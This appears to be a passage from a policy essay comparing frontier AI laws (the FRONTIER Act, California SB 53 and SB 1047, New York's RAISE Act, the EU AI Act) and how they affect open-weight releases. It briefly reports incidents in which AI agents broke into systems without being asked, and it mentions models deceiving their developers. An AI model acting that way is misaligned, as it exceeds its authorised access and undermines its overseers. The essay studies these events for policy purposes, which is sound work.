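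The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, has a similar history. The June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, already included duties for frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes mandates for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act appeared two days after OpenAI's admission. The attack gave them a better argument for a proposal they already had, as Kingdon would lead us to expect.

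In the September letter, a direct response to the attack, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and nine other representatives from both parties asked House leaders to take up legislation on oversight, security and transparency immediately. They wrote that Congress could not rely on "clearly risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They also cited incidents that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. FedScoop and Common Dreams, in their accounts of the letter, mention no request to restrict open weights, which would have been poorly suited to preventing break-ins by companies' own models.

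The House leadership was not eager to act. Speaker Mike Johnson had said days earlier that Congress was less qualified to write the rules than the people developing AI, and Trump had dismissed the idea of guardrails. The House then recessed until after the November elections. The Associated Press reported that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

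Companies that wanted binding rules began to propose their own. In October Anthropic offered legislators a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. No other part of the government could suspend a model. These limits would have given Anthropic some protection against another order like the one in June. That benefit to Anthropic doesn't make the bill a bad idea. LawAI, a think tank, also criticised the June order as a scramble that used powers never designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process.

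House Democrats promised investigations and new rules at a hearing on 2 December. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Beyer and two colleagues had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the month before. The act would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, disclose research that AI systems do on their own, and pay civil penalties for violations.

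Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, wanted to know first where existing law fell short. One fairly clear gap is that the main federal law against hacking requires someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and in many of the reported incidents nobody had asked the agents to break in. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, replied that people had designed the test environments and supervised the runs, so the law could hold them to a standard of reasonable care. Either approach would bind the company that runs the model, whether or not its weights are public.

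### How the frontier laws treat open weights

Existing laws mostly require developers to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report on its capabilities and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and assess those risks. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state.

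SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits an open release. A developer can comply and still publish the weights, because the law sets no maximum level of risk. The developer could violate the law if its own framework promised safeguards that an open release would undo, but it writes that framework itself and can draft it with open release in mind.

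New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. The original version would have restricted open releases much more, because a model's risk depends partly on whether its developer can still control it.

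Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York laws among the closely related statutes that the FRONTIER Act would override. Definitions still differ from one law to another, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as a frequent obstacle to legislation. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that for an incident to be reportable, the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, or a model that deceives its developer. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the Hugging Face attack under them. Under the FRONTIER Act, losing control of a model would be enough to require a report.

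The European Union's AI Act does more to limit risk, and its threshold is lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some paperwork, unless the model counts as a systemic risk. A licence that makes large hosts sign a separate agreement, as Kimi K3's does, would probably not qualify for the exemption anyway.

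| Rule | Compute threshold | Exemption for open weights | Does it set a standard for acceptable risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | None | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | None | No, after the amendments |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 operations | None at this level | Developers must reduce risks, but the Act sets no numerical limit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 operations | None in the sponsors' summary | Yes, for the largest developers |
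| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | None | Yes |

ChinaTalk estimated that, as of October 2026, the largest Chinese training runs were still between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26. The American laws would therefore have covered none of the Chinese models in the cases above, while the European law could cover the largest of them. A law written for all frontier developers can still miss DeepSeek, because a company that trains efficiently or learns from other companies' models needs less computing power to reach the same ability.

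All these rules can apply to foreign companies. New York's rules cover models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and the FRONTIER Act would cover any developer in interstate or foreign commerce. The European Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, and a foreign developer must usually appoint a representative there. Fines are harder to collect from a company with no office or customers in the jurisdiction. The EU can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights are public, the developer can only take down its own files.

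### What SB 1047 would have required

California nearly adopted a stricter law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

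Two of its duties worried developers of open-weight models. One required a developer to be able to shut its model down fully. Critics read the first version of this duty as covering copies on other people's computers, which a developer who publishes weights cannot promise to shut down. Legislators later limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, which largely solved the problem.

They only partly solved the other problem, that developers also had to guard against harm from derivative models. In the final text, anyone who spent at least $10 million and used at least 3×10^25 operations on further training became responsible for the result. Below that level, the original developer stayed responsible. Removing a model's safeguards costs a tiny fraction of that amount, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the modifications that worry people most. Before publishing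 a model, it would have had to consider what the model could do after a stranger altered it.

This is a sensible question to ask about an open-weight model, since strangers will alter it, but it is much harder to answer than for a hosted one. The bill did allow exemptions for weaker models. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an analysis of an earlier draft, explains that a developer could claim one by showing that its model was not capable of causing massive harm. The burden on open release would therefore have fallen mainly on models near the frontier. Newsom's stated objection was instead that the bill gave too much importance to a model's size and cost and might overlook smaller models that were just as dangerous.

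### When a general rule restricts open release

The FRONTIER Act revives the idea of acceptable risk in another form. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent spending on AI would have to hire a licensed outside assessor. The assessor would judge whether the developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the risk. Judging by the sponsors' summary, failing the assessment would not by itself ban the model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only if the catastrophic risk was imminent. The suspension could last up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

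Suppose Congress went further and made this standard a condition of release. A company has trained a model that is very good at hacking. Tests suggest that, without safeguards, the model has a 10 percent chance of helping attackers cause a $10 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the company hosts the model, it can watch for attackers and close their accounts, which prevents nine disasters in ten. Assume the benefits are $500 million however the company releases the model. These figures are invented, and real ones would be far less certain.

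| Release | Chance of a disaster | Expected harm | Do benefits of $500 million outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with monitoring | 1 percent | $100 million | Yes |
| Open weights | 10 percent | $1 billion | No |
| Open weights, with a less capable model | 1 percent | $100 million | Yes |
| Open weights, when a similar model is already public | 3 percent added | $300 million | Yes |

The law in this example applies the same test to everyone and never mentions open weights. But it restricts the release of the company's best model, though not the less capable one, because the company is allowed to sell access to its best model but not to publish it. A general rule becomes a release restriction when a model is safe enough only because its developer keeps control of it.

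The same law is stricter for open releases if developers must keep meeting its standard after release. When someone finds a new way past a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can add a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable, and meet the standard again. A developer that has published the weights can't correct a mistake, so a careful developer would publish only models well below the limit. A duty to detect misuse and cut off users would rule out open release even for weak models.

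A law that requires only testing has a much smaller effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory tests by CAISI, the government's testing centre, which would have no power to block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Under this rule the company could publish the hacking model despite a terrible result, though it would have to justify the release to its customers and perhaps to a court.

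The last row of the table depends on how legislators define the risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, help with a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", so the Act considers only the marginal risk from such help. This is fair to a developer that publishes second, since keeping its model private would prevent less harm. It also means a Chinese company below the American compute threshold could publish a dangerous model and make it easier for an American competitor to publish one too.
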